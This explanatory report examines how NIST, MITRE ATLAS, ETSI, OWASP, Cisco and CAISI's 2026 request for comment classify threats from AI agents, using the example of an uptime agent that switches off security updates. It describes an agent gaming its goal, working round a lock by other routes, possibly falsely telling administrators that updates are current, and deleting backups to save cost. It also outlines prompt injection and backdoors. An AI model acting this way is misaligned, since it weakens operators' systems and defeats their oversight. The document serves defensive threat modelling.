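# The AI model itself as a threat source in government and standards-body threat lists for AI agents

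## What counts as a threat source in computer security

Computer security means protecting information, and the machines and networks that carry it, from harm. US law divides this aim into three properties. Confidentiality means only people with permission can read the information. Integrity means nobody alters or destroys it improperly. Availability means authorised users can access the information and systems when they need them.

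Government agencies and standards bodies publish lists of threats to help security teams decide which harms to plan for. Recent lists cover AI agents, which are AI models joined to software that lets them take actions such as running code or sending messages. Some of these lists name only attackers and the inputs or components that attackers corrupt, while others also include harm that begins with the model, with no attacker involved. Whether such harm belongs on a security list depends partly on the meaning of "threat source", which security practitioners settled well before anyone was running AI agents.

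Four government agencies wrote many of the documents this report covers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, does measurement research and writes technical standards and guidelines. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend the networks of US civilian agencies and advises the operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign intelligence from communications and protects the US government's classified and military systems. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) handles signals intelligence and cyber security for Australia.

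### Threats, sources and vulnerabilities

The standard vocabulary is in NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30 Revision 1). NIST (2012) published it as part of a joint task force with US defence and intelligence bodies. The guide is mainly for US federal agencies, but NIST encourages state governments and private companies to use it too.

NIST defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system, for example by exposing information or blocking access to it. A threat event is the occurrence itself, such as a file leak or a server outage, and a threat source is the origin of that event. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat source could exploit. NIST includes not only software flaws but also badly defined business processes and poor governance.

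NIST's 2012 definition of a threat source covers an intent and method aimed at exploiting a vulnerability, as well as a situation and method that may exploit one by accident. A threat source therefore need not have any intent. It can be a storm, or a tired administrator who types the wrong command. Some later definitions in NIST's online glossary fit such cases better because they include weaknesses that are "exploited or triggered", and a flood can trigger a weakness without exploiting it. The term "attack" is narrower. CISA's *Explore Terms*, an online glossary, reserves it for an intentional attempt to get past a system's security controls.

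The same event can have several possible sources. NIST gives the example of a provisioning server, a machine that sets up accounts and other machines, going offline. An outsider could have flooded it with traffic, a malicious administrator could have taken it down, an honest administrator could have made a mistake, or the hardware or power could have failed. Someone who saw only that the server was down could not tell which of these five sources was responsible.

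A threat model states which sources, routes and harms a defender plans for. The sources need not be attackers, but research on AI agents often considers only attackers. For example, the formal threat model in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) covers only an adversary's position (outsider, malicious user, or someone in the supply chain), how much they know about the system, which of the three properties they target, and whether they attack once or persistently. It cannot represent a fire or an administrator's mistake.

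### The four types in NIST's guide

NIST sorts threat sources into four types, and the type settles what a risk assessor then has to rate.

| Type | What NIST lists under it | What the assessor rates |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Individuals (outsiders, insiders, trusted and privileged insiders); groups; organisations such as competitors, suppliers, partners and customers; nation-states | Capability, intent, targeting |
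| Accidental | Users; privileged users and administrators | Range of effects |
| Structural | Computer equipment, from storage to sensors; temperature, humidity and power controls; software, from operating systems to mission-specific applications | Range of effects |
| Environmental | Fire, flood, hurricane, earthquake, bombing; unusual natural events such as sunspots; failures of telecommunications or electrical power | Range of effects |

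Only adversaries have intent, so the assessor estimates what they want, along with their capability (skill and resources) and how closely they have targeted this particular organisation. For every other type of threat source, the assessor estimates how much of the organisation's computing an "error, accident, or act of nature" would affect, on a scale from few resources to almost all of them. The assessor bases likelihood on those three estimates for adversaries, and on historical evidence and other data for the other types.

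NIST illustrates "non-adversarial" with a list of eighteen sample events, nine of which are fires, floods, storms or an earthquake. Most of the others are human mistakes, such as giving a user too many privileges, or equipment problems, such as a corrupted disk or a screen that has become unreadable with age.

In the guide, only adversaries engage in what NIST calls threat shifting, where an adversary who notices a safeguard changes the timing, target, resources or method of the attack to get round it. A flood does not adapt to a levee in this way, so a defender against floods can build to a known height and stop.

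### AI agents and what can go wrong with them

In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) described an agent as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more text. The scaffolding turns some of the model's output into actions, such as running a command on a server or sending an email, and feeds the results back to the model as text. This loop repeats, often many times, with little or no human supervision.

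Instructions and information both reach the model as text, so an attacker can plant text that the agent may obey as if it were an instruction. This is called prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from May 2026, gives the example of a phishing email that gets an agent monitoring an inbox to download malware.

Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the data from which a model learns so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. A backdoor is behaviour that someone deliberately hides in a model and that appears only in response to a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase or date. Poisoning the data is one way to create a backdoor.

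Two other terms apply even without an attacker. Specification gaming is meeting the letter of a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. A misaligned objective is a goal that a model in effect pursues but that its developer or operator did not intend. The two overlap, but specification gaming can result entirely from how the task was worded, while a model with a misaligned objective may go wrong even on a well-worded task. "In effect" means that the definition describes a pattern in the model's behavior, so using it does not require deciding whether a model can want things.

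### One harm, three sources

The Australian guidance gives a one-sentence example of specification gaming, which is expanded here. A company tells the agent managing its server to maximise uptime, the share of time the server is running. The agent has permission to change the server's settings. Security updates, which close holes that attackers already know about, require the server to restart. If it restarts once in a thirty-day month and is down for ten minutes, uptime is about 99.98 per cent. Even if nothing else ever goes wrong, the agent can reach 100 per cent only by stopping the restarts.

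One night the agent switches off security updates. There are at least three ways this could have come about.

(a) An attacker planted text on a support page for the server's software, saying that administrators should disable automatic updates at once because of a serious fault. The agent read the page and treated the text as an instruction.

(b) The model had a backdoor. Before the company bought it, someone had trained it to disable updates whenever a certain trigger appeared, and the trigger appeared that night.

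(c) The company asked for uptime and gave the agent permission to turn off updates. Updates cause reboots, which reduce uptime, so the agent turned them off. Nobody planted anything to make it do so.

The harm is the same in all three cases. The improper change to the server's configuration is already a loss of integrity, and it leaves the server running with known vulnerabilities. If an intruder finds one, confidentiality and availability will be lost too. The server's log entry may also be identical, but the source differs. In (a) the source is a person who wrote on a web page. In (b) it is a person who tampered with a model, perhaps years earlier and without this company in mind. In (c) no such person exists.

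Security researchers have built this separation into their tools. *AgentCanary* (2026), a test framework for agents, uses a grid with "risk entry", how danger enters an agent's work or emerges from it, on one side and "risk impact" on the other. It criticizes earlier lists for mixing the two, which it says made it impossible to tell whether a failure was due to the attack source or the consequence. NIST's provisioning server example also illustrates the separation. Four of NIST's five explanations for that server fit easily into its four types of threat source, but version (c) does not obviously fit.

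### Finding a place for the agent that avoids reboots

Versions (a) and (b) are easy to classify because in both an adversary uses the agent as an instrument, much as they would use a virus. Each of NIST's threat source types fits version (c) only partly, and each for a different reason.

The adversarial type comes closest to describing the agent's position, since a "privileged insider" also works inside the organisation with broad permissions. But every entry under this heading is a person or a body made up of people. NIST's definition of an adversary, which the US Election Assistance Commission's *common cybersecurity terminology* (2017) reproduces, covers individuals, groups, organisations and governments that conduct harmful activities or intend to. The rating scales are another obstacle. An assessor could probably rate the agent's capability, but the intent scale has no band for a source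 that was trying to do what its operator had asked. Although the scale goes down to zero, even its lowest band describes an adversary who "seeks to usurp, disrupt, or deface" the organisation's systems.

The accidental type covers "erroneous actions taken by individuals in the course of executing their everyday responsibilities". "Everyday responsibilities" fits the agent well, since its whole job is to keep a server running, but "individuals" and "erroneous" do not. Switching off updates was the correct action given the agent's goal and permissions. It would also be correct on every other server under the same instruction, so the agent could be expected to repeat it, unlike a typing error.

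The accident could be put down to human error. Somebody wrote a careless goal, and somebody gave the agent a permission it did not need, which is much like the "incorrect privilege settings" on NIST's list of events. This reading is fair and may be good enough for a task this simple, but it gets weaker as tasks get longer. An assessor has to name the error in advance, and a goal such as "maximise uptime" looks like an error mainly to someone who has already seen what the agent did with it.

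At least one method for assessing agents does use the accidental type. *MATRA* (2026), which adopts NIST's taxonomy, recommends always including an accidental source when a system can use tools on its own, to allow for harm from hallucination, where a model presents a false statement as true. An agent that disabled updates because it had wrongly concluded that they were malware would clearly fit this type, but the agent in version (c) got its facts right.

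Software fits most naturally under the structural type, and NIST lists "mission-specific application" among its examples. But NIST describes this type as failure through ageing, running out of some resource, or other circumstances beyond what the equipment was meant to cope with, and here nothing wore out or ran short. Some misbehaviour by agents does fit that description. Princeton's *RFC AI Agent Security*, a response to CAISI's request, reports that the same agent, given the same task under identical conditions, frequently produces different outcomes, and argues that agents can therefore pose a threat without being misaligned. An agent that disabled updates on one run in fifty, for no reason anyone could find, would be a fairly ordinary unreliable part. NIST also has an entry for parts that fail together, such as several disks of the same age from the same supplier, and this applies well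 to a company running forty copies of one model.

The structural type no longer fits if the company notices that updates are off, turns them back on and locks the setting. A failing disk would not respond to the lock, but an agent with the same goal might, by repeatedly postponing the restart or stopping the installer each time it starts. Whether a particular agent would do so should be tested, but the Australian guidance warns that agents built on language models may bypass system-level instructions in pursuit of their objectives. Such a change of method in response to a safeguard would amount to threat shifting, but NIST's glossary ties that term to adversaries and their "intent to do harm". The behaviour that would matter most to a defender here therefore falls under the one type that requires a hostile purpose.

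The environmental type is the worst fit for an AI model. It covers disasters and infrastructure failures outside the organisation's control, whereas a company that uses an AI agent chooses its goal, gives it its permissions and can switch it off. The type does fit in one respect, because a company that rents its model from a developer cannot look inside it or retrain it, just as it cannot repair the power grid.

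Later adaptations of the guide have mostly left this gap open. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) lists three groups of sources: malicious humans, hacked agents, and accidental or non-malicious sources such as configuration errors and mismatched software versions. An agent that turns off updates to avoid reboots, without having been hacked, can only go in the accidental or non-malicious group. NIST itself has recently used more precise language. The announcement of its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) (SI stands for "super intelligence", the agency's term for AI since that autumn) distinguishes attacks on AI systems from harms that arise from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". It lists unintended actions separately from malfunction, evidently because someone at NIST considered them different.

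NIST calls the 2012 table "exemplary", meaning an example, and expects organisations to tailor it, so it isn't a ruling on what counts as a threat source. Version (c) also fits the general definition of a threat source fairly easily: a situation (a goal and a permission) and a method (changing a setting) exploit a weakness without hostile intent. Whether a model should count as a source in its own right is a separate question. An assessor who wanted to add a row for the model would have trouble with NIST's forms. The form for adversaries has columns for capability, intent and targeting, while the form for all other sources has a single column for range of effects instead. For the agent that avoids reboots, the assessor would need range of effects to record how many servers it looks after and capability to judge whether it could find a way round the lock, but neither form has both columns.

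## Threat catalogues from NIST, MITRE, ETSI and OWASP

A security team can check a published catalogue for threats that apply to its own systems instead of working out every threat from scratch. NIST publishes a classification of attacks on AI, as does MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. ETSI, a European standards body, sets baseline security requirements for AI systems. OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit known for its "top ten" lists of software risks, has published similar lists for agents.

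The example of the agent that switched off security updates to maximise uptime has three versions: (a) an attacker had planted text on a web page, (b) someone had built a backdoor into the model, and (c) there was no attacker. All four organisations cover (a) and (b), but only OWASP has entries that clearly cover (c).

### How NIST classifies an attack

NIST's catalogue covers adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the way AI models learn from data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the last finished edition, numbered AI 100-2 E2025. Two of its six authors worked at the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute, government bodies that test advanced models. A draft successor now exists, but the method of classification comes from the 2025 edition.

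Each attack is classified on five axes, one of which is the type of system. Predictive systems, such as spam filters, sort things or make forecasts. Generative systems, which include agents built on language models, produce text, images or other content.

Attacks are also classified by the stage of the system's life at which they occur. During training, an attacker can corrupt the data, the code or the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). After deployment the model is finished, and the attacker influences it mainly through its inputs.

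The remaining axes describe the attacker:

- **Goals and objectives.** Three of these match the three properties that computer security protects: availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise ("privacy" is this field's usual word for confidentiality). For generative systems there is a fourth, misuse enablement, where the attacker gets round restrictions that the system's owner has put on it, for example to obtain instructions that a chatbot normally refuses to give.
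- **Capabilities.** An attacker of a generative system may control some of its training data, the model's parameters, or resources that the model will read, such as web pages. The attacker may also simply be able to send it queries.
- **Knowledge.** A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between.

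NIST added the fourth goal, misuse enablement, because generative models had created a new problem. This goal does not correspond to any of the three classic properties, which suggests that NIST is willing to extend the scheme. But it is still an attacker's goal, so the scheme still requires an attacker.

An index at the front gives each type of attack a code. For example, NISTAML.015 is prompt injection through material the model reads, which NIST calls "indirect". One technique can serve several goals, so this code appears under availability, integrity and privacy.

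### The three versions on NIST's axes

The table shows what happens when someone tries to enter the three versions of the uptime example.

| Axis | (a) Planted text | (b) Backdoor | (c) No attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Generative | Generative | Generative |
| Stage of the attack | Deployment | Training | No attack took place |
| Attacker's goal | Integrity violation | Integrity violation | No answer |
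| Attacker's capability | Control of a web page | Control of the model | No answer |
| Attacker's knowledge | Black-box is enough | White-box | No answer |

Versions (a) and (b) are routine entries, and the catalogue gives defenders plenty of useful detail on both. For (a), Vassilev and colleagues describe how attackers hide instructions in parts of a page that people cannot see, or split them into stages, so that a harmless-looking instruction sends the model to a second page containing the real one. For (b), they report that backdoors can persist after a customer trains the model further for its own purposes or gives it extra safety training.

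The company does not belong in the last column as the attacker, because it did not have an attacker's goal. NIST does allow the attacker to be the system's main user. In a "direct prompting attack", that user enters the hostile instruction, and here the company was the main user and entered the instruction. But in an integrity violation, an attacker interferes with a system so that it fails at its intended objectives and produces what the attacker wants instead. The company wanted a healthy server and was not trying to interfere with anything.

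Treating the model as the attacker works no better. All four capabilities are ways to reach a model from outside, through its training data, its parameters, the material it reads or its queries. The agent used none of these, but instead used a permission the company had given it. The knowledge axis rates how much the attacker knows about the model, which makes little sense if the attacker is the model.

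NIST's definition of an integrity violation comes close to covering version (c), though. It requires that the system fail at its intended objectives and that its output serve the attacker's objectives. An agent that leaves its server open to known attacks has arguably failed at what the company intended, so (c) meets the first condition but not the second. NIST could include (c) by dropping the second condition, without recognising a new kind of harm.

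That would help in practice, because a company that finds its updates switched off may be unable to tell (b) from (c). Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Goldwasser and others on backdoors that are undetectable even in theory, and say these would be a serious problem for buyers of models if they proved practical. Searching a model and finding no backdoor does not prove there was none. If a catalogue required an attacker for every entry, investigators would have to determine whether there was a backdoor before they could classify the event.

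### Unwanted behaviour in the 2025 edition

In their executive summary, Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws in design and implementation that cause failures "outside the context of adversarial use, such as inaccuracy". This also excludes what the agent in version (c) did, even though that agent had its facts right. A reader could easily conclude that the exclusion concerns little more than wrong answers, because inaccuracy is the only example given and a mild one.

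The index entry "Misaligned Outputs" (NISTAML.027) covers attacks in which someone plants instructions that make a model produce content for the attacker's benefit, such as false summaries, recommendations for fraudulent products or links to fake login pages. "Misaligned" here means that an attacker has changed the output so that it no longer matches what the user wanted. A compliance officer who searched the index for the word would find only this entry and might well mistakenly think that the index covers threats from the model itself.

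The taxonomy's explanatory text does mention unwanted behaviour that has no attacker behind it. According to that text, general training on large amounts of data gives a model many tendencies, some of them possibly "harmful or unwanted by the model developer". Developers then use further training to curb these, for example by having people compare the model's answers and rewarding the kind they prefer. The taxonomy has entries for attackers who undo this further training, but none for an unwanted tendency that survives it without an attacker's help.

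Near its end, the taxonomy also cites a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of showing an undesired behaviour, some prompts will trigger it. From this it concludes that training a model to show a behaviour less often, without eliminating it, leaves the model open to hostile prompts. But a small chance also matters when nobody is attacking. If an agent does something harmful on one task in 100,000 and its users give it ten million tasks, the harm will occur about a hundred times. The taxonomy would have a code for an attacker who made the behaviour more likely, but not for those hundred cases.

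Some of NIST's advice would help against version (c) anyway. Vassilev and colleagues suggest defending against hostile prompts by designing systems on the assumption that a model may take any undesirable action it is able to take. A company that followed this advice would not let an uptime agent change the update settings, which would prevent all three versions. Other advice only protects against attackers. Filtering instructions out of web pages could stop (a) and searching the model for hidden triggers might stop (b), but neither would prevent (c). A team that worked through the entire catalogue would therefore get some protection against (c) as a side effect, but could not learn from the catalogue how much.

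### The draft of November 2026

NIST published the draft of the next edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, Vassilev and colleagues, 2026) on 9 November 2026, with the new number SP 2400-102 E2026, and is taking comments until 18 December. Five of the six people who wrote the 2025 edition worked on it. The abstract is almost word for word the same as the old one, but with "SI" in place of "AI".

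The main change is the draft's focus on agents. In 2025, agents had a two-paragraph section, which noted that security research on them was still at an early stage. NIST (2026) announced the draft as "focused on attacks on Agentic SI Systems" and pointed to a new index of attacks on agents, alongside the general one.

According to the abstract, the draft still classifies attacks by life-cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. As in 2025, this classification therefore has no place for an agent that causes harm when nobody is attacking it. Neither the abstract nor the announcement mentions misaligned behaviour, even to exclude it.

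The limit matters more now that the index focuses on agents. Much of the 2025 edition was about image classifiers and chatbots, and few readers would have taken it for a complete account of what can go wrong with those. Readers are more likely to make that mistake with an index about agents, because agents can do a good deal of damage by themselves. A person can ignore a chatbot's odd answer, but an agent with the same odd tendency may change a server before anyone notices.

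### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE's catalogue, ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), follows the pattern of ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. ATLAS is a grid in which each column is a tactic, meaning the adversary's goal at that point, such as getting into a system or smuggling data out. Under each tactic, MITRE lists techniques for achieving it, supported by case studies of real attacks and researchers' exercises. Some of the newer techniques concern agents, such as planting false information in an agent's memory or altering its configuration.

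In version (c), the agent's action resembles an ATLAS technique, since an intruder who wanted to keep a server vulnerable might well turn off its updates. But the action does not fit any ATLAS tactic, because the agent was trying to do what the operator asked, not to weaken the server or get past anyone's defences.

ATLAS covers one kind of mistake that models make by themselves, but only when an attacker exploits it. Models that help programmers sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. ATLAS lists one technique for discovering these invented names and another for publishing something malicious under them, so that programmers who follow the model's recommendation install malware.

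### ETSI EN 304 223

The European baseline for AI cyber security, ETSI EN 304 223, sets requirements rather than listing attacks. It grew out of a voluntary code of practice that the British government published in January 2025, and its thirteen principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. One requirement is threat modelling, and the examples given are all attacks: data poisoning, and methods of recovering information about the training data from the finished model. A company that considered only these examples would miss version (c).

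Other requirements apply whether or not there is an attacker. Companies have to assess an AI system's permissions on other systems and grant only those it needs. A company doing this should question why an uptime agent can turn off updates. Operators also have to analyse their logs for unexpected behaviour. The standard lists data drift and poisoning as possible causes. Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives in use, and it happens without an attacker. A company that followed the whole standard would therefore have a fair chance of preventing (c) or noticing it quickly, even if its threat model never included the agent.

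### OWASP's lists for agents

OWASP was the first of the four to give misbehaving agents their own entries. Its *Agentic AI: Threats and Mitigations* (2025) is the first in a series of guides on agent security. OWASP calls it a "threat-model-based reference" and includes a reference threat model, so the guide has a broader aim than NIST's taxonomy of attacks.

The guide lists "misaligned and deceptive behaviours" as a threat, which covers agents that take harmful or forbidden actions in pursuit of their objectives, including by deceiving people. The description does not require anyone to have tampered with the agent first. Version (c) fits the "misaligned" part well, since the agent did something harmful to meet its target, but not the "deceptive" part, because the agent made its change openly and the change was logged. If the agent had also told the administrators that all updates were current,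 version (c) would fit both.

In December 2025 OWASP followed this with its "Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026". Some entries involve an attacker and others don't, and the wording makes it fairly easy to tell which. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, quotes the definition of the first entry, "Agent Goal Hijack" (ASI01), which begins "Attackers manipulating an agent's objectives, task selection, or decision pathways". Version (a) belongs under this entry, but version (c) does not because nobody manipulated the agent.

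The tenth entry, "Rogue Agents" (ASI10), starts from the agent instead. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises it as "Compromised or misaligned agents act maliciously while appearing legitimate." The word "or" means that an agent can be rogue without being compromised. "Maliciously" is harder to apply to the agent that avoids reboots, which bears nobody any malice. Aikido, a security software company, summarises the entry in almost the same words but has the agents act "harmfully", which covers (c) without difficulty.

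Aikido's examples support the broader reading. In one, an attacker's single prompt injection causes an agent to keep sending out private data. In another, a "cost optimizer" deletes backups because storing them costs money. This is version (c) with a different target, since the agent meets its goal but the company loses something it never thought to mention. In a third, an agent assigned to approve requests silently approves unsafe ones, which could happen with or without an attacker.

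ASI10 uses "rogue agent" in both of its common senses, for an agent that an attacker has taken over and for one that departs from its task unprompted. Aikido's remedies for this entry are strict governance, sandboxing (running the agent in an isolated environment), behaviour monitoring and kill switches. There is a case for combining the two senses, because these remedies all act on the agent and work the same way whatever the cause, which a defender may not know during an incident.

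The disadvantage is that an incident log that records only "ASI10" does not show which response is needed. After a takeover, investigators need to find the planted text or tampered component and look for other systems the same attacker has reached. After an incident like the deleted backups, there is no intruder to find, and the company has to rewrite the goal, remove the permission, and check every other agent with the same instructions. *AgentCanary* criticised earlier lists for this same confusion of source and consequence.

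An older OWASP list, for applications built on language models in general, has an entry on "excessive agency". It covers systems that have more tools, permissions or independence than they need, whatever caused the model to go wrong. In NIST's 2012 vocabulary, this is a vulnerability, not a threat source. The entry works well for the uptime agent, because the needless permission to disable updates is a weakness in all three versions. It works less well for an agent that needs powerful permissions to do its job, because those permissions are not excessive.

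Cisco, which sells network and security products, has gone further than OWASP in separating the two kinds of case. Its taxonomy first appeared in the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025). Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* then announced a second version with a new top-level category, "Agentic Autonomy Failures", containing three techniques and eight sub-techniques. Cisco said it had seen such failures recently. The labels fit a little awkwardly because the taxonomy calls its top-level categories "objectives" and the entries beneath them "techniques". Those terms usually describe attackers, and an autonomy failure is not normally anyone's objective. But a defender who uses Cisco's list can at least record such a failure separately from a hijacking.

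### Whether attack lists should cover harm without an attacker

NIST and MITRE could reply that they never presented their lists of attacks as full threat models. Vassilev and colleagues also leave out conventional cyberattacks, such as breaking into the platform on which a model runs, because other taxonomies cover those. They call their terms and definitions a starting point, and say they deliberately do not address how organisations should decide whether to use AI given the attacks they describe. In their closing discussion, they raise the possibility that AI security involves considerations outside both their own field and conventional cybersecurity.

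The narrow scope also makes the catalogue more useful for its purpose. Every entry has an attacker with certain capabilities, so a defender can look up, for instance, everything an attacker could do by controlling a web page that the agent reads. Entries like version (c) would be blank on most of the axes and would not appear in such a search.

NIST deals with harm of this kind elsewhere. A week before it released the draft, NIST published its workshop report on AI incidents, which covers unintended actions as well as attacks. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published in October, is about incidents in which AI systems "do not act as intended or authorized". On this view, the work is split across separate documents, and a company that wants a complete account should read all of them.

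Organisations are told to build their threat models from these lists. When the US government asked for comments on the security of AI agents in January 2026, its notice in the Federal Register (2026) named AI 100-2 among NIST's existing resources on the topic. Joint government guidance from May 2026 recommends ATLAS and OWASP's lists. NIST states in both the 2025 abstract and the new one that it means the taxonomy to inform other standards and guides "for assessing and managing the security" of AI systems, and assessing security is the purpose of a threat model.

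Companies are also turning the lists into tools. In slides about the 2025 edition, Vassilev said that the index would make it easier for industry to build products that check compliance. OWASP's scoring system for agent risks includes a mapping for use in "risk assessment and compliance workflows". The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes OWASP's lists as "widely recognized as industry standards" and combines them with STRIDE, a threat-modelling method that sorts threats into six kinds, such as tampering and denial of service.

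The same people also work on several of these documents. In *Agentic Security*, a set of slides on NIST's website, Sotiropoulos (2026) lists roles that include co-leading OWASP's Top 10 for agents, representing OWASP in a NIST consortium on AI safety, and writing the implementation guide for the British code from which ETSI's standard developed. Such overlap is normal in standards work and probably makes the documents more consistent. It can also spread gaps from one list to others, though here it could equally spread OWASP's broader view.

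This shows that officials and vendors encourage organisations to start from the lists, and that some of those who do so notice that something is missing. It doesn't prove that organisations plan only for attackers. The Cloud Security Alliance added two categories of its own to STRIDE. One of them, "misunderstanding", covers bad assessments by a model that result from "a lack of context or malicious intervention", and a lack of context needs no attacker. The uptime agent might be an example, since nobody had told it that updates mattered. Cisco complained in its 2025 report that ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and OWASP's top tens each covered "only slices" of the problem.

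The defence works for someone who reads NIST's taxonomy from the beginning, because the exclusion is in the executive summary. It works much less well for someone who sees the taxonomy as a set of codes inside a compliance product, because it is easy to copy the codes into other tools without the sentence about scope. Such a product could check the uptime company's safeguards against every code in the index and report no gaps on the night the agent turned off the updates.

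A taxonomy of attacks can avoid this without an entry for version (c) if its index includes a line, with its own code, that lists harm without an attacker as out of scope and names the document that covers it. A compliance product would then import that line with the rest of the index, and its users would see that they still had to check that item.

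## The US request for comment of January 2026

NIST's list of attacks could cover versions (a) and (b) of the uptime example, but another part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), asked the public about all three. On 8 January 2026, CAISI published a request for information on the security of AI agents, and it took comments until 9 March. Such requests are not binding, and agencies use them to collect evidence before writing guidance. CAISI said the replies might inform its testing and technical guidelines.

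CAISI came to the subject through research on attacks. The only work by its own staff that it cites is a January 2025 technical post on testing agents for hijacking, in which an attacker takes control of an agent. The summary at the top of the request also focuses on attacks, and the only dangers it lists are "hijacking, backdoor attacks, and other exploits". The background section is much broader.

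### Attacks, backdoors and uncompromised models

CAISI concentrates on "novel risks" that come from having a model inside the agent, and sets aside weaknesses that agents share with other software, such as faulty login checks. The first risk it lists is adversarial attacks, which can happen during training or at "inference time", when the finished model is in use. The planted web page in version (a) is an attack at inference time. The second is models with intentionally placed backdoors, as in version (b).

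Attacks and backdoors overlap, because a poisoning attack during training can leave a backdoor. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, a news release that followed four days later, groups the threats differently, with poisoned models under "insecure models" and hostile input in a separate group. It hardly matters which grouping a company uses, since every case involves someone tampering with something.

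The last risk on CAISI's list is that "uncompromised models" can still threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability. CAISI's examples are models that game their specifications or otherwise pursue misaligned objectives. Version (c), where the agent turned off updates because they cause reboots, clearly fits this description.

The word "uncompromised" limits this category to events without an attacker. If anyone poisoned the model, hid a backdoor in it or fed it hostile text, the event belongs under one of the other headings. An investigator therefore has to rule out those causes first, and an undetectable backdoor could lead to the wrong classification. Planning is easier because a company doesn't have to prove that the model is uncompromised before asking what its uptime agent would do with permission to change the update settings.

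NIST's news release words the condition a little differently, as harm "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". For example, a backdoor triggered by a date could make an agent misbehave on that date, although nobody has sent it anything hostile that day. The release's phrase alone would include this case, but the request's wording excludes it because the model is compromised. The request's wording is therefore the better test for separating threat sources.

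CAISI included a source of harm that the attack lists leave out, but it kept computer security's traditional list of harms, so only harm to the three protected properties counts. The uptime agent qualifies because it made an improper change to a server, but an agent that insults a customer does not. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, described a harder case in its reply to CAISI. An agent with no access to email discovers that it can send someone a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. The agent had permission to edit the calendar, and if the message held no secrets, it is unclear which of the three properties was harmed, though most operators would still want to know about it.

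### What CAISI had authority to ask, and what it asked

CAISI cites 15 U.S.C. 278h-1(b), under which NIST supports measurement research and best practices for AI systems, including "their safety and robustness to adversarial attacks". Because the provision covers safety as well as robustness to attack, CAISI could ask about harms that involve no attacker. CAISI also cites NIST's general functions, which include helping industry improve the quality of its products, and an agent that leaves its server unpatched is a quality problem.

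CAISI limited the request to agents whose actions make lasting changes outside the agent itself, which rules out ordinary chatbots and systems that only look up documents. It did not want general material on the security of generative AI. It also did not want comments on people using agents to carry out cyberattacks, unless these bore directly on the security of agent systems.

The exclusion of cyberattacks suggests that CAISI set the scope by whether an organisation can rely on the agent it runs, not by whether an attacker is involved. The request leaves out the case of a criminal who uses an agent to break into a stranger's network, but it covers the uptime agent, which involves no adversary.

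The questions are less even-handed than the background. There are 24 under five headings, and CAISI marked nine as priorities for respondents with limited time. None covers uncompromised models separately. The standard phrase is "security threats, risks, or vulnerabilities", and the first question is about those "currently affecting AI agent systems". The word "affecting" suits an attack on an agent, but not version (c), in which the agent works as well as it ever did and the server is in danger. CAISI's example of a control inside the model is robustness to prompt injection. Respondents could write about misaligned objectives, but they had to raise the subject themselves.

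Some questions apply equally well when there is no attacker. Question 4(a) asks how to limit an agent's access to its surroundings, and 4(b) asks about ways to undo or roll back "unwanted actions". Both are on the priority list. A company that can restore the previous day's update settings within a minute has less immediate need to know why they changed.

### How many replies took up uncompromised models

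There is no published count of the comments that dealt with harm from uncompromised models. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a review of the filings by the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, puts the number of substantive comments at over 80. It reports a consensus that indirect prompt injection was the most serious threat. It addresses harm by an authorised agent most directly in the last of its ten takeaways, a list of proposals for shared infrastructure.

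NIST published its summary of the replies in May 2026 as AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). According to the abstract, commenters "widely agreed" that agents present novel security threats, that these threats hold back adoption, and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. The abstract gives no figures and does not mention misaligned objectives or specification gaming. It describes its subject as "the security threats facing AI agents", which again treats the agent as the target.

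Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) is almost entirely about uncompromised models, and its five signatories said they expected most other replies to focus on attacks and backdoors. The Technology Policy Institute's review is consistent with that prediction but doesn't prove it, because a company that ranks prompt injection first can still write at length about agents that misread their instructions.

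### The case that NIST had a gap

Anthropic argued most directly for treating the agent as a possible source of harm. It said that NIST's existing guidance assumes harm comes from either an outside adversary or a person deliberately misusing the system, and that no document addresses a working agent that no one has tampered with and that does damage while staying within its permissions.

Anthropic's evidence comes from NIST's own publications. NIST's attack taxonomy excludes failures without an adversary. A footnote in its draft guidance on misuse, AI 800-1, excludes accidental harm to public safety. Its guide to secure development, SP 800-218A, covers only the stages before deployment. All seven illustrative incidents in its incident response guide, SP 800-61, begin with "an attacker". The most telling example is the profile for generative AI, AI 600-1. The public draft of April 2024 listed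 "misalignment or mis-specification of goals" among its risks, but the final version of July 2024 did not. Anthropic calls each of these decisions reasonable on its own terms but objects that they all leave out the model itself as a threat source.

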